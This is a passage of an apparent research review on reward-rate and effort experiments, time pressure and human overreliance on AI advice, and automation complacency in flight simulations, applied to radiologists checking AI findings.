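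Otto and Daw calculated each participant's average reward rate, R, as a running average of earnings per second. They weighted recent earnings more heavily, so a reward counted for half as much after just under four minutes. The table shows what happened when R rose by one standard deviation. Its figures are converted from Otto and Daw's regression coefficients. Where two figures appear, the text and tables of their paper give different values.

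| Task | People analysed | Response time | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing dots | 32 | 4 ms shorter | 13% lower |
| Simon task | 50 | 2 or 4 ms shorter | 10% lower |
| Switching rules | 33 | 5 or 7 ms shorter | 11% or 17% lower |

The effects were in the direction the theory predicts, but small. Someone who normally got 65% of the dot questions right would have dropped to about 62%.

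Otto and Daw found signs that participants were less accurate when R was high even at the same speed, so hurrying may not fully explain these extra errors. On the conflict trials of the Simon task, a higher R went with 23% lower odds of a correct answer at the same response time. In the dot task, a model of evidence accumulation suggested that when R was high, participants settled for less evidence and also took it in more slowly.

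In the rule-switching task, slower answers were no more accurate than fast ones, so participants had no reason to trade accuracy for speed. They still made more mistakes when R was high. Otto and Daw tentatively suggest that a high reward rate makes people withdraw effort by reflex, even when they gain nothing by it.

The theory also predicts that people will try harder when the current question pays more. A question worth 80 cents deserves more care if recent ones have paid 20 cents than if they have paid 80. But the amount on offer had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy in any of the three experiments, even though participants' behavior seemed to reflect the value of their time. Otto and Daw suggest that a number on a screen may affect people less than money they have just received, or that the opposing effects of the current reward and the average may have obscured each other.

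Two later studies extended this work. In *The average reward rate modulates behavioral and neural indices of effortful control allocation*, Lin and colleagues (2022) report that brain activity linked to control also changed with the reward rate. This makes it more likely that participants really were exerting less control, but it doesn't show why, since people who relaxed for another reason could show the same brain activity.

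In *Seizing the opportunity*, Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2021) tested whether children, adolescents, younger adults and older adults differ in how they weigh the effort of cognitive control against its benefits. Such differences could also help explain why control varies with age, which psychologists usually attribute to the maturing and ageing of the prefrontal cortex.

### The 2026 replication

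The most informative test so far is *Dissecting the contribution of recent reward versus recent performance history* (Spronkers, Koolschijn and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered replication of the Simon experiment whose authors include Otto and Daw. The researchers tested 69 people in person and excluded one who missed more than a quarter of the trials, leaving 68. Participants first did 120 trials without reward. They then had 20 minutes to earn points towards a bonus of up to €2.50, and completed 421 trials on average.

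In pilot tests, people got 95% of the easy trials and 88% of the conflict trials right, which left little room for improvement. Spronkers and colleagues therefore shortened the time limit by 100 milliseconds, to half a second on most trials.

Spronkers and colleagues reproduced the main finding that participants made more errors on conflict trials when their reward rate was high. The odds of a right answer fell by about 11% for each standard deviation increase in reward rate, so someone who normally got 80% of these trials right would drop to about 78%. Reward rate made no difference on the easy trials. The evidence was clear with the averaging period from the original study (p = 0.003) but borderline when they re-estimated that period from their own data (p = 0.055).

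Response times didn't change with the reward rate. Otto and Daw had found slightly faster answers, but Spronkers and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues had also found a change in accuracy without a change in speed. If only the opportunity cost of time mattered, people should have answered faster when the reward rate was higher. They took just as long and were less accurate, as though they were putting less effort into each moment.

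The current stake again had no effect on how careful participants were, whether it was 10 points or 90. This made Spronkers and colleagues wonder whether people were taking in the size of the rewards at all.

### Recent success instead of recent pay

In these experiments, a participant's reward rate rises when the stakes go up and when she gets more answers right, because wrong and late answers earn nothing. Spronkers and colleagues separated these two effects by calculating a second running average that counted every right answer as 1 and every other answer as 0, whatever the stake.

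This accuracy rate predicted errors much better than the reward rate did. When the accuracy rate rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a correct answer fell by about a third on both easy and conflict trials. Once the analysis included the accuracy rate, the reward rate explained nothing further. The two rates shared only about 9% of their variation, so the analysis could in principle have detected a separate effect of reward size.

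Suppose one participant has just given ten right answers worth 90 points each and another has given ten worth 10 points each. If people track what their time is worth, the first participant should now try less hard than the second. The results suggest that both would ease off by about the same amount.

Because people might still have been counting rewards while ignoring their size, Spronkers and colleagues also looked at the 120 trials before the paid part, when participants saw only whether each answer was correct. Participants again made fewer mistakes when their recent accuracy had been low. They couldn't earn money in these trials, so the value of a minute's pay can't explain this result.

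Spronkers and colleagues think people may have been monitoring their own performance, concentrating harder when they made too many mistakes and relaxing when they were doing well. If so, people in the earlier experiments were responding to their success, which happened to raise their pay, rather than to the pay itself. The finding casts serious doubt on the best-known behavioural evidence that people track the value of their time. But the comparison between accuracy and reward was exploratory, unlike the replication, and needs to be tested separately.

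Some of the accuracy effect could also be a statistical artefact. If someone gets exactly two of four questions right, in random order, and the first answer is right, only one of the other three can be. Success then seems to lead to failure even if her effort never changed. An analysis that compares a person's recent accuracy with her average for the same session can produce a weaker version of this pattern. The distortion is larger in short sessions, and the estimated effect was in fact larger in the 120 unpaid trials than in the paid ones. Other differences between the two phases could explain that. Simulating people whose effort never changes would show how much of the effect is real. The same distortion could affect the original finding, since right answers also raise the reward rate.

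The replication's result has several possible explanations. The stakes may not have been noticeable enough, in which case the experiment barely tested whether people respond to the value of their time. Fatigue may also have played a part, since someone who has been very accurate may have been working hard and need to ease off. But participants got no worse as the session went on, which is evidence against a steady build-up of fatigue. Participants also differed, and some may have attended to the rewards while others attended to their mistakes.

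A supporter of the opportunity-cost model might reply that being told "correct" is itself rewarding, so the accuracy rate is also a reward rate. Consistent with this, people answered faster in the unpaid trials when their recent accuracy was high. But they didn't do so in the paid trials, and the reply doesn't explain why 90 points had no more effect than 10. Spronkers and colleagues conclude that the theory could still be right, and that researchers need better ways to vary how rewarding people's surroundings seem to them.

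### Something better to do

In the reward-rate experiments, the only alternative to the current question was another question of the same kind. Neither Otto and Daw nor Spronkers and colleagues measured how much effort people felt, so their results show what people do but don't test the 2013 model's claim that people feel opportunity cost as strain.

Embrey, Mason and colleagues (2025) tested that claim directly in *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*. In three experiments, participants did a demanding task, rated how effortful and boring it was, and had an alternative whose value the experimenters varied. Most of the evidence comes from the N-back task, in which people watch a sequence of items and report when an item matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier.

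The first experiment varied the value of the alternative task. Participants did the N-back and a mental addition task, each worth 5 or 50 points, and for one group the two tasks had unequal values. The opportunity-cost model implies that a 5-point task should feel harder when the other task is worth 50. But the value of the alternative affected neither the ratings nor performance.

The other two experiments changed how enjoyable the alternative was. For some participants it was a video game (a Mario game in one experiment and Pong in the other), and for the rest it was counting words. The ratings of effort and boredom may have depended on the alternative, but accuracy and response times did not change to match.

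This weakly supports the claim about feeling. In a 2024 conference abstract, *The effect of opportunity costs on cognitive effort*, Embrey and colleagues wrote that the enjoyable alternatives affected people's ratings. In the published paper, they wrote only that the alternatives may have affected the ratings, and they concluded that the three experiments provide no strong evidence for opportunity-cost theories.

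The failure to find an effect on performance is not decisive evidence that there was none. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* report that, in the second experiment, the estimated effect of the alternative on accuracy was −0.10 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to 0.25. The effects that Otto and Daw measured were between about −0.10 and −0.18 for each standard deviation of reward rate. These values are well inside the interval, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

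### Mistakes as a reason to stop

In the third experiment, participants could leave the N-back task and return to a screen where they chose what to do next. Embrey and colleagues counted how often people stopped and then picked the alternative. People were more likely to do this after making more mistakes in the current block. Those who could play Pong left somewhat more often than those who could only count words, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

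Embrey and colleagues suggest that people may dislike hard tasks because they dislike getting things wrong. That would make an easier task attractive even when it is no more enjoyable and pays no better.

An aversion to errors is probably not the only reason people avoid mental effort. In six experiments reported in *Decision making and the avoidance of cognitive demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010), people chose between courses of action that needed more or less cognitive control. They tended to choose the less demanding one, and neither a wish to avoid errors nor a wish to save time fully explained the preference. The result fits an intrinsic effort cost, k, though it doesn't rule out an opportunity cost.

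Mistakes seem to have opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. In the Simon task, people did better after a period of low accuracy, while in the N-back task, people who made many errors tended to leave. A likely reason is that people who dislike making errors can either try harder or switch to something else, and the Simon participants had nothing to switch to.

### Effort or an empty wait

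*Do humans prefer cognitive effort over doing nothing* reports 12 studies in which people chose repeatedly between a mental task, such as simple addition, and an effortless alternative that offered very little, such as doing nothing or watching a computer do the task. People showed little tendency to avoid the effort, and some results hinted that they preferred it.

This is what the opportunity-cost model predicts for people with nothing better to do. But it doesn't show that k is zero. Doing nothing is unpleasant too, and people may have disliked the effort but chosen it to escape boredom. The studies recorded choices, which depend on both the strain of the task and the tedium of the alternative.

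*Choices favoring cognitive effort in a foraging environment decrease* (Toro-Serey, Kane and McGuire, 2021) compared mental effort with waiting when both took the same time. Participants received offers of 4, 8 or 20 cents. They could refuse an offer and move on to the next one sooner, or collect the money by spending a fixed period on a demanding mental task, squeezing a handgrip or waiting, depending on their group. When collecting took 10 seconds, for example, they would earn most by refusing every 4-cent offer, because the time was worth more than 4 cents.

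Time was worth the same amount in every group, so a person who cared only about earnings would have made the same choices in each. The people doing mental work accepted more offers than would maximize their earnings, while those who waited or squeezed accepted fewer. If mental effort had an intrinsic cost, we would expect the reverse.

In a second experiment, each participant faced all three kinds of demand in turn. At first people again accepted more offers that required mental effort, but the difference disappeared as they gained experience. Toro-Serey and colleagues suggest that the mental task made time seem to pass more quickly, and that people corrected this impression once they could compare the task with waiting. If people had valued the mental work for its own sake, the difference should have lasted.

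If this is right, people don't respond directly to the value of their time, because they first have to judge how much time a task takes. A person absorbed in a difficult task could underestimate how much time it is taking from her other work.

### What carries over to AI review

These experiments only modestly support the idea that a radiologist will check less because other work has become more valuable. In the reward-rate studies, people did worse when they were earning more, but recent success explains that result at least as well. The best test of a real alternative to the task found a possible change in how effort felt but no detectable change in performance.

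The effect sizes from the reward-rate experiments don't carry over to checking AI advice. Most of the tasks in those experiments gave people about half a second to answer, so they couldn't spend another minute on a hard question. Checking an AI recommendation can take several minutes, and a radiologist can skip it. Her choice is more like that of the N-back participants who could leave for another task. Their errors were a better predictor of leaving than the appeal of the other task was.

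The replication raises the possibility that radiologists could check AI advice less after a run of correct cases, even when they aren't busy, if people relax after repeated success. This is an inference from the Simon task, and none of these experiments measured how often anyone checks advice.

Such runs would be common with accurate software. If each finding has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 20 findings in a row have a 36% chance of all being right. The next finding still has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a radiologist who had relaxed would be more likely to accept an error.

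She might also have a good reason to check less. If she doesn't know how accurate the software is, a run of correct findings is evidence that it rarely makes mistakes, so under the checking rule she should check less often. People doing the Simon task had no such reason, because the trials were in random order and ten right answers gave them little information about whether the next circle would be on the misleading side. Less checking after a run of correct advice could therefore be either a lapse or a reasonable response to the evidence.

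Another difference is that participants in the Simon task learned within about a second whether they were right, whereas a radiologist may learn of a missed tumour months later or never. She might treat the software's agreement as a sign of success, and would then feel successful even when she and the software had made the same mistake.

Catching an error might restore a radiologist's attention, but perhaps not at once. Participants in the 2026 replication were slower and less accurate on the trial right after a mistake. Improvement was linked only to accuracy over a longer period. If AI review works similarly, a radiologist may not read the next scan any better after catching a wrong finding.

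An experiment could separate these explanations by telling reviewers the AI's true accuracy, so that a run of correct advice teaches them nothing about it. It would independently vary the length of the runs and the value of the other work waiting for the reviewers. If they checked less after long runs even when no other work was waiting, the opportunity cost of attention could not explain the drop. Recent success could not explain a drop that occurred only when the waiting work became more valuable.

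## Whether time pressure makes people accept AI advice unchecked

The experiments on reward rates involved no advice, so they don't show how people respond to AI advice under time pressure. Other experiments have tested this. Most measure how often people accept the advice, but only a few record whether people looked at the evidence first.

### Medicines for aliens

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online workers to solve logic puzzles by choosing a medicine for a sick alien. The screen listed the alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines. Two medicines were valid for each alien. The one that treated more of the symptoms scored 1 point, the other scored half a point, and anything else scored nothing.

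A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. Each recommendation came with a reason that participants could check against the rules. One group saw the advice together with the puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and no advice, and a fourth group never got advice.

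Two clocks created the time pressure. One counted down the time left in the session. The other counted down a "recommended time" of 60 seconds for each alien, then turned red at zero and continued into negative numbers, but there was no penalty for going over.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in one shift and off in the next. When the advice came first, people accepted 51% of the wrong or inferior recommendations without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.13). People who started without the clocks worked more slowly in that shift, but after a shift with the clocks, they kept up the faster pace in the next shift without them.

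Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people worked for one 20-minute session, either with the clocks throughout or without them. The table shows the averages.

| Help from the AI | Overreliance: no clocks, clocks | Seconds per puzzle: no clocks, clocks | Score per puzzle: no clocks, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86, 44 | 0.66, 0.51 |
| Advice first | 0.41, 0.59 | 76, 41 | 0.77, 0.74 |
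| Advice after a first answer | 0.36, 0.44 | 79, 55 | 0.79, 0.76 |
| Random mix | 0.50, 0.44 | 76, 54 | 0.73, 0.73 |

When the advice came first, overreliance rose from 41% to 59% under time pressure (p = 0.008). This is the clearest measured evidence that time pressure can increase overreliance. The rise was smaller when people answered before seeing the advice, and average overreliance fell slightly in the mixed group.

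The two experiments differ mainly in how people behaved without the clocks. When the advice came first, people took about 40 seconds per puzzle with the clocks in both experiments. Without the clocks, they took 48 seconds in the first experiment and 76 in the second. Practice is unlikely to explain the gap, since everyone worked for 20 minutes. People in the first experiment seem to have learned a pace during the timed shifts and then kept it. This experiment did not test whether radiologists do the same, but if they do, they could spend less time checking advice on a quiet afternoon after a rushed morning.

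### A clock that changed no payoffs

The clocks made people hurry but did not change how much a minute was worth. Everyone in the second experiment had 20 minutes and received a flat payment of $7. In both groups, spending an extra minute on one alien left a minute less for the next. The best performer in each condition won a $3 bonus, but about 46 people competed for it in each AI condition, so it was worth less than 7 cents to the average participant.

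If the bonus rewarded total points, the group without clocks had the same reason to work fast as the group with them, but it worked more slowly. At the average speeds in the table, people who saw the advice first would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes with the clocks and 16 without. At their average scores, they would earn roughly 22 points with the clocks and 12 without.

If people responded only to the true opportunity cost of attention, the clocks should have made no difference. The opportunity-cost model could still explain the result if people respond to an estimate of what their time is worth, and a visible countdown raises that estimate. But people may also have taken the 60 seconds of "recommended time" as how long the researchers expected them to take, as they would a manager's target, or the red digits may have made them anxious and less able to concentrate. The experiment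 can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't test the model's claim about strain, because Swaroop and colleagues report speed, accuracy and overreliance but no ratings of felt effort.

It also doesn't show that people stopped checking. With the clocks running and the advice on screen, they still took 41 seconds per puzzle on average, far longer than it takes to click on a recommendation. They may have spent some of that time verifying the AI's reason.

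Someone could also check only part of the evidence in these puzzles, confirming that the recommended medicine was valid without finding out whether another was better. Accepting the inferior medicine after such a check would still count as overreliance.

The scores are compatible with this. Four recommendations in ten were wrong or inferior, so a rise of 18 percentage points in overreliance means people accepted about seven more bad recommendations per 100 puzzles. If all seven replaced the best medicine with a wrong one, the average score would fall by about 0.07. If they replaced it with an inferior but valid one, it would fall by about 0.04. The actual fall of 0.03 suggests the milder kind of mistake, but the evidence is weak because the averages are imprecise and hurried people may also have accepted more good advice.

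### Which answer comes first

Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people anchor on a recommendation. They start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it as they think, so with less time they stop closer to it. Swaroop and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people given more time were less anchored to an AI's recommendation and relied more on their own knowledge.

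The checking rule can explain the same result. When the advice comes first, people can accept it at once but need time to find a reason to reject it. If they have already worked out their own answer, they can compare the advice with it, so a deadline should matter less. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could show people a recommendation and say that the computer picked it at random. Anchoring could still pull their answers towards it, but nobody following the checking rule would accept it.

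The mixed group in the second alien experiment provides further evidence that the order matters. Its members sometimes saw the advice first and sometimes had to answer first. In an exploratory analysis of those working with the clocks, the half who overrelied most scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. They also took longer when they answered first, so the extra time may explain the gain as much as the order does.

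A deadline can have opposite effects on whether people accept AI advice, depending on when it falls. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to give a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of time pressure in the first period depended on the task. In the second period, people were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time.

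Cao and colleagues also found that people generally stuck to their first answers. Hurried people may settle for whichever answer they already have, which is the AI's when the advice comes first and their own when it comes second. This is an inference from two different tasks, but it would explain why time pressure sometimes increases reliance on AI and sometimes reduces it. If so, a radiologist who sees the software's tags as soon as she opens a scan would accept more of them under a deadline.

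Time pressure can also increase people's reliance on AI advice by making their first answers worse. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They had unlimited time for both answers and knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

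The table gives the main results. The accuracy of the first answers is calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Trials on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers more often after a shorter look, but they may not have become more deferential. Their first answers were wrong more often, so the system disagreed with them more often. From the longest viewing time to the shortest, wrong first answers rose by about 15% and changed answers by about 20%, so the extra disagreements could explain most of the rise in changed answers.

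Following the system was also sensible, because it was far more accurate than the participants, who would have done better by accepting every verdict. They were most willing to switch when they were least sure. When the system was right, they changed their answer on 30% of trials where they had been guessing, compared with 7% where they had been certain. This fits the models of limited attention, in which people rely more on a machine when they know less.

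Hua and colleagues also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors after a shorter look, but found no significant increase. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell between first and final answers by 44% of its starting level after a 2-second look, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10 seconds. This pattern roughly fits the prediction, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time, too few to show whether the pattern is real. The faces had also disappeared by the time the verdict appeared, so the experiment measures how readily people defer to advice they can't verify.

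### How much of the evidence people examine

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured how much people checked by tracking how they searched X-ray images of bags. The whole image appeared for a fifth of a second and then turned grey, and participants used the mouse to move a small window over it and reveal parts of it. The computer recorded how much of the image they uncovered before they decided whether the bag held a gun or a knife.

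The 45 participants had either 5 or 10 seconds to search each bag. For half the bags, an automated aid indicated whether there was a threat, and it was right 85% of the time. Its answer stayed on screen during the search.

People stop searching once they find a weapon, so they search more thoroughly when there isn't one. With 10 seconds, participants uncovered 22.7 percentage points more of the image when a bag held no weapon than when it held one. With 5 seconds, the difference was 16.8 points. The aid also reduced the difference, from 22.0 points to 18.0.

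Time pressure and automated advice each led people to examine less, but Rieger and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two on any measure. A tight deadline cut searching about as much without the aid as with it. On this evidence, hurried people look less at everything, including the things an AI has already judged. With only 45 people, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate interaction.

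Ignoring the aid made sense for many participants. They got 88.3% of the bags right without it, slightly better than the aid itself, and 86.3% right with it. Rieger and colleagues think a more accurate aid or a tighter deadline might have made people depend on it more. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) used a highly reliable aid in a simulated medical search. People again searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid, but the aid offset the loss of accuracy that time pressure otherwise caused.

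Searching less after an "all clear" may be reasonable. In the luggage experiment, the aid missed one weapon in every block of 60 bags and raised eight false alarms, so about one in 23 "all clears" was wrong, compared with about one in five warnings. If all mistakes are equally bad, the checking rule implies that people should search harder after a warning. At a real airport, a missed weapon is far worse than a false alarm, so people there might need to search harder after an "all clear".

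### More acceptance, or worse judgement

Accepting advice more often can improve decisions. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with plenty of time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Time pressure reduced this underreliance. People tended to follow the aid and did as well as it did, or better. An experimenter who looked only at cases where the aid was wrong would have missed this improvement, because people who follow a reliable aid more closely also accept more of its rare mistakes.

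In Haduong and Smith's *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants seemed to rely more on AI advice under a time limit, and their accuracy fell. Two measures of appropriate reliance also fell: how often people adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong.

If people had become more willing to accept advice, the first measure should have risen. Both measures fell, which suggests that people got worse at telling good advice from bad. That is closer to what lost capacity would produce, but they may also have spent too little time on each decision to tell the difference. In the same study, by contrast, people who stood to lose money took 40% longer over their first answers.

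People under time pressure may also use automation more often without changing how they work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) had people plan missile strikes by matching missiles to missions, and tightened the timing towards the end. The planners then used the automated tool more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. How often people use a tool is therefore a poor guide to how carefully they check its output.

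### Pathologists and programmers

Most participants in these experiments were novices. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) studied a pathology task in which participants estimated the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. They scored reliance on the AI from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 estimates in each condition. Confidence hardly changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 out of 5.

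These averages combine good and bad advice, so they don't measure overreliance. They also combine how often pathologists are swayed with how far they move. Suppose pathologists' first estimate is 30%, the AI's is 50%, and the score is the fraction of that gap they close. A rise in the average score from 0.49 to 0.55 could mean that every pathologist moves an extra 1.2 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, or that six more in every 100 abandon their own estimate and adopt the AI's.

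If the AI is wrong, fewer people make errors in the second case, but their errors are far more serious. A shift of 20 percentage points could affect a patient's treatment much more often than a shift of about one point, which would rarely matter unless the estimate was close to a cut-off. A study of experts should therefore report separately how often people adopt wrong advice and how large the resulting errors are.

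The experiments so far mostly used aids that gave one short answer, often with an error rate the researchers had chosen. Current AI tools can write a whole program, which gives people much more to check. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experienced freelance programmers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and the rest had four. Claude and ChatGPT were the main tools in 70% of the sessions.

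The researchers recorded each session as a sequence of steps. For every step that involved AI, a language model estimated the steps a person would have taken alone. If n is the number of steps observed and m is the estimated number without AI, then

offloading score = (m − n) / m.

A programmer who took 60 steps on a job that would have taken 100 without AI would score 0.4. The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018).

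The programmers in a hurry also reused the AI's output directly more often (in 25.6% of the labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours) and rejected it less often (15.6% compared with 22.8%). These figures come closer than the overall score to showing that people accept AI output unchecked. But a language model assigned the labels, under instructions to prefer "reuse" when someone took over output directly, even if they verified it afterwards.

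The two groups used AI in almost the same number of steps, 17 with one hour and 18 with four. The four-hour group took 157 steps without AI, compared with 132 for the one-hour group. Some of that extra work may have been checking, but the measures don't show how much. The study also planted no errors for people to find, so it can't show whether the one-hour group let more mistakes through.

The study is weaker evidence about time pressure than its p-value suggests. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as known that time pressure increases reliance, and used the two time limits to test whether their new score could detect it. The usual measures, such as the share of code that came from AI and ratings of mental demand, did not differ significantly between the groups, so someone who doubted the effect could attribute the result to a flaw in the score. The score does have separate support, because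 when 20 of the programmers rated samples of the estimated steps from their own sessions, they disagreed with only 15% of them.

Pay also complicates the comparison. The programmers earned their usual rate of $20 to $30 an hour. If they could bill for the time they used, those with the four-hour limit earned money for each extra minute they spent reading the AI's code, while those with the one-hour limit had no extra time to bill for. The groups would then have differed in how much they could earn by checking, as well as in how much time they had.

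### Varying pay instead of time

These experiments show that deadlines and clocks can change how people use AI advice. None of them made other work more valuable while keeping the time allowed the same, so they can't show whether people check less because other work is worth more. They also didn't double the pay for every activity at once, which could distinguish people who skip checking because their time is valuable for other work from people who have a fixed dislike of checking.

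The luggage experiment comes closer to testing which checks people drop first. In it, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, people found weapons equally well in any part of the image, but with 5 seconds, they were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter. They seem to have given up the searches least likely to find anything.

This would happen if people weighed the gain from each search against the time it takes, but also if they weighed it against a fixed amount of effort per search. All quarters take about the same time to search, so the one with the least gain per second also has the least total gain.

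Testing whether time pressure makes people less able to check advice requires comparing checks of equal length. The luggage experiment doesn't allow that comparison, because people with 5 seconds moved the window faster than people with 10 seconds, uncovering 14.7% of the image per second compared with 11.3%. On bags that held a weapon, the two groups uncovered about as much of the image, but people with 5 seconds missed more weapons. They may have been less able to recognise a weapon, or just had less time to look at each part of the image.

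A direct test of opportunity cost would keep the time fixed and vary the pay for a second task. Suppose everyone has 30 minutes to review the same 20 AI recommendations and spends any remaining time on the second task, transcribing receipts. The evidence for each recommendation stays hidden until the reviewer opens it, so the computer can record every check and how long it takes. Reviewers know that the AI is wrong 30% of the time, and they lose 20 cents for each error they accept.

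If a check takes half a minute and catches 80% of errors, it is worth 4.8 cents on average (0.3 × 0.8 × 20 cents). Each check costs 2 cents in lost earnings for a group paid 4 cents a minute to transcribe, and 8 cents for a group paid 16 cents a minute. To earn as much as possible, people in the first group should check every recommendation and people in the second should check none.

Half the people in each group would also see a countdown like the one in the alien experiment. The countdown would not change the length of the session or the pay. The predictions in the table are all derived, and each assumes that only one explanation is true.

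| What drives checking | Transcribing pays more | A countdown appears |
|---|---|---|
| The actual value of time | Fewer checks | No change |
| An estimate of that value, which a clock can raise | Fewer checks | Fewer checks |
| A fixed effort cost for each check | No change | No change |
| Capacity, which a clock can reduce | No change | Checks of the same length catch fewer errors |

Reviewers would first need to practice both tasks to learn how much they could earn by transcribing. They should also rate how effortful each check felt, to test the opportunity-cost model's account of strain.

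The experiment would need to be larger than most of those on time pressure. About 140 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as that of the clocks, if the rate of checking varies as much between people as overreliance on the AI did in the task with the aliens' medicines.

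## Whether other tasks draw attention away from checking

Other tasks can take attention away from checking even when people have enough time. Psychologists studied this early on in flight simulations, where automated equipment watched for faults while people did the rest of the flying. Much like our radiologist, these people had to notice when a machine that was often right was wrong.

### Watching a machine while flying

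Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a PC flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. Participants kept a moving marker on target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They were also supposed to notice the malfunctions that the routine missed.

For some people, the automated routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

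Parasuraman and colleagues called the poor monitoring "complacency". They measured it, but the result applies to AI advice only by analogy. Their participants looked for faults that the machine had failed to report, as the radiologist does when she looks for a tumour that the software didn't tag. Checking a tag already on the screen is a different task, and seeing the tag reminds her to do it.

A shortage of attention can't explain the result by itself. Everyone who had other tasks had the same ones, so if tracking and fuel management had used up people's attention, those with varying automation should have missed as many failures as those with constant automation. They missed fewer, so they seem to have had enough attention to monitor the system. This suggests that the people with constant automation also had enough but used it elsewhere.

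The experiment doesn't show why participants used their attention elsewhere. The extra tasks were demanding and presumably also valuable, since participants were meant to do them well. Adding these tasks therefore changed both the demand on participants' attention and the value of using it for something other than checking.

### What wins the competition for attention

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. A manual task suffers as soon as the person neglects it, while an automated task usually continues without them. On this account, people miss failures because of how they divide their attention, even when they aren't lazy or careless.

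The same reasoning would apply to a radiologist whose phone rings while she is looking at a scan that software has tagged. The scan would be easier to neglect than the phone, because the software has already offered an assessment of the scan and nobody else will answer the phone. This follows from the opportunity-cost account, but the flight simulations did not test it.

The account is compatible with all three explanations of why a busy reviewer checks less, because it leaves open what decides which task wins.

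Explaining a missed failure by a shift in attention can be circular. If the only evidence that someone's attention shifted is that she missed the failure, the shift can't explain the miss. Researchers need a separate measure of attention, such as where she was looking.

### Looking less often on purpose

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency" in 2000. In a passage that the aviation consultancy Aerossurance quotes in *Complacency*, they write that calling an operator complacent blames her for missing a signal when the fault may lie in a poorly designed system. An operator with several things to watch has to look away from each most of the time, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that she checked too rarely.

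According to SKYbrary, an online library on aviation safety, an investigator who calls someone complacent must show that the person looked at something less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to define for someone supervising a machine.

Checking can stop being worthwhile even when the average reward rate, R, is low. Suppose, as an invented example, that the automation misses one fault every ten minutes on average, and each missed fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds. A pilot who glances at the gauge for one second, at a random moment, has a 1 in 60 chance of finding a fault. If catching one is worth 10 points, the glance is worth a sixth of a point on average. A second of steering is worth the same when R is 10 points a minute. The pilot should therefore look if R is below 10 points a minute. Above that, he does best never to look, even though he will then catch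 none of the faults the automation misses.

This is the checking rule applied to a single glance, so Moray and Inagaki's objection is close to an opportunity-cost argument. The argument also explains why people did well when monitoring was their only task, since R was then close to zero and they gained nothing by looking away.

The two arguments have different purposes. The opportunity-cost model tries to explain why people withdraw attention and what that feels like, while Moray and Inagaki asked what an investigator may fairly conclude from a missed signal. Boredom could lead a pilot to look at the gauge exactly as often as he should, even if he has no sense of what his time is worth.

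The optimal-sampling argument is less able to explain the difference between constant and varying automation. The varying automation was as reliable as the better constant automation half of the time, and as unreliable as the worse one the rest of the time. If the constant groups were about equal in size, the two kinds of automation failed about equally often overall. A rule based only on how often the machine fails would then predict little difference, yet people with constant automation did much worse.

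A more elaborate version of the argument can account for this. When automation has changed before, each glance lets a person see how well it is working now, as well as giving her a chance to catch a fault. She learns less from each glance if the automation has never changed, so it would make sense to look less often. But this is a guess about what participants were doing, made after the result was known.

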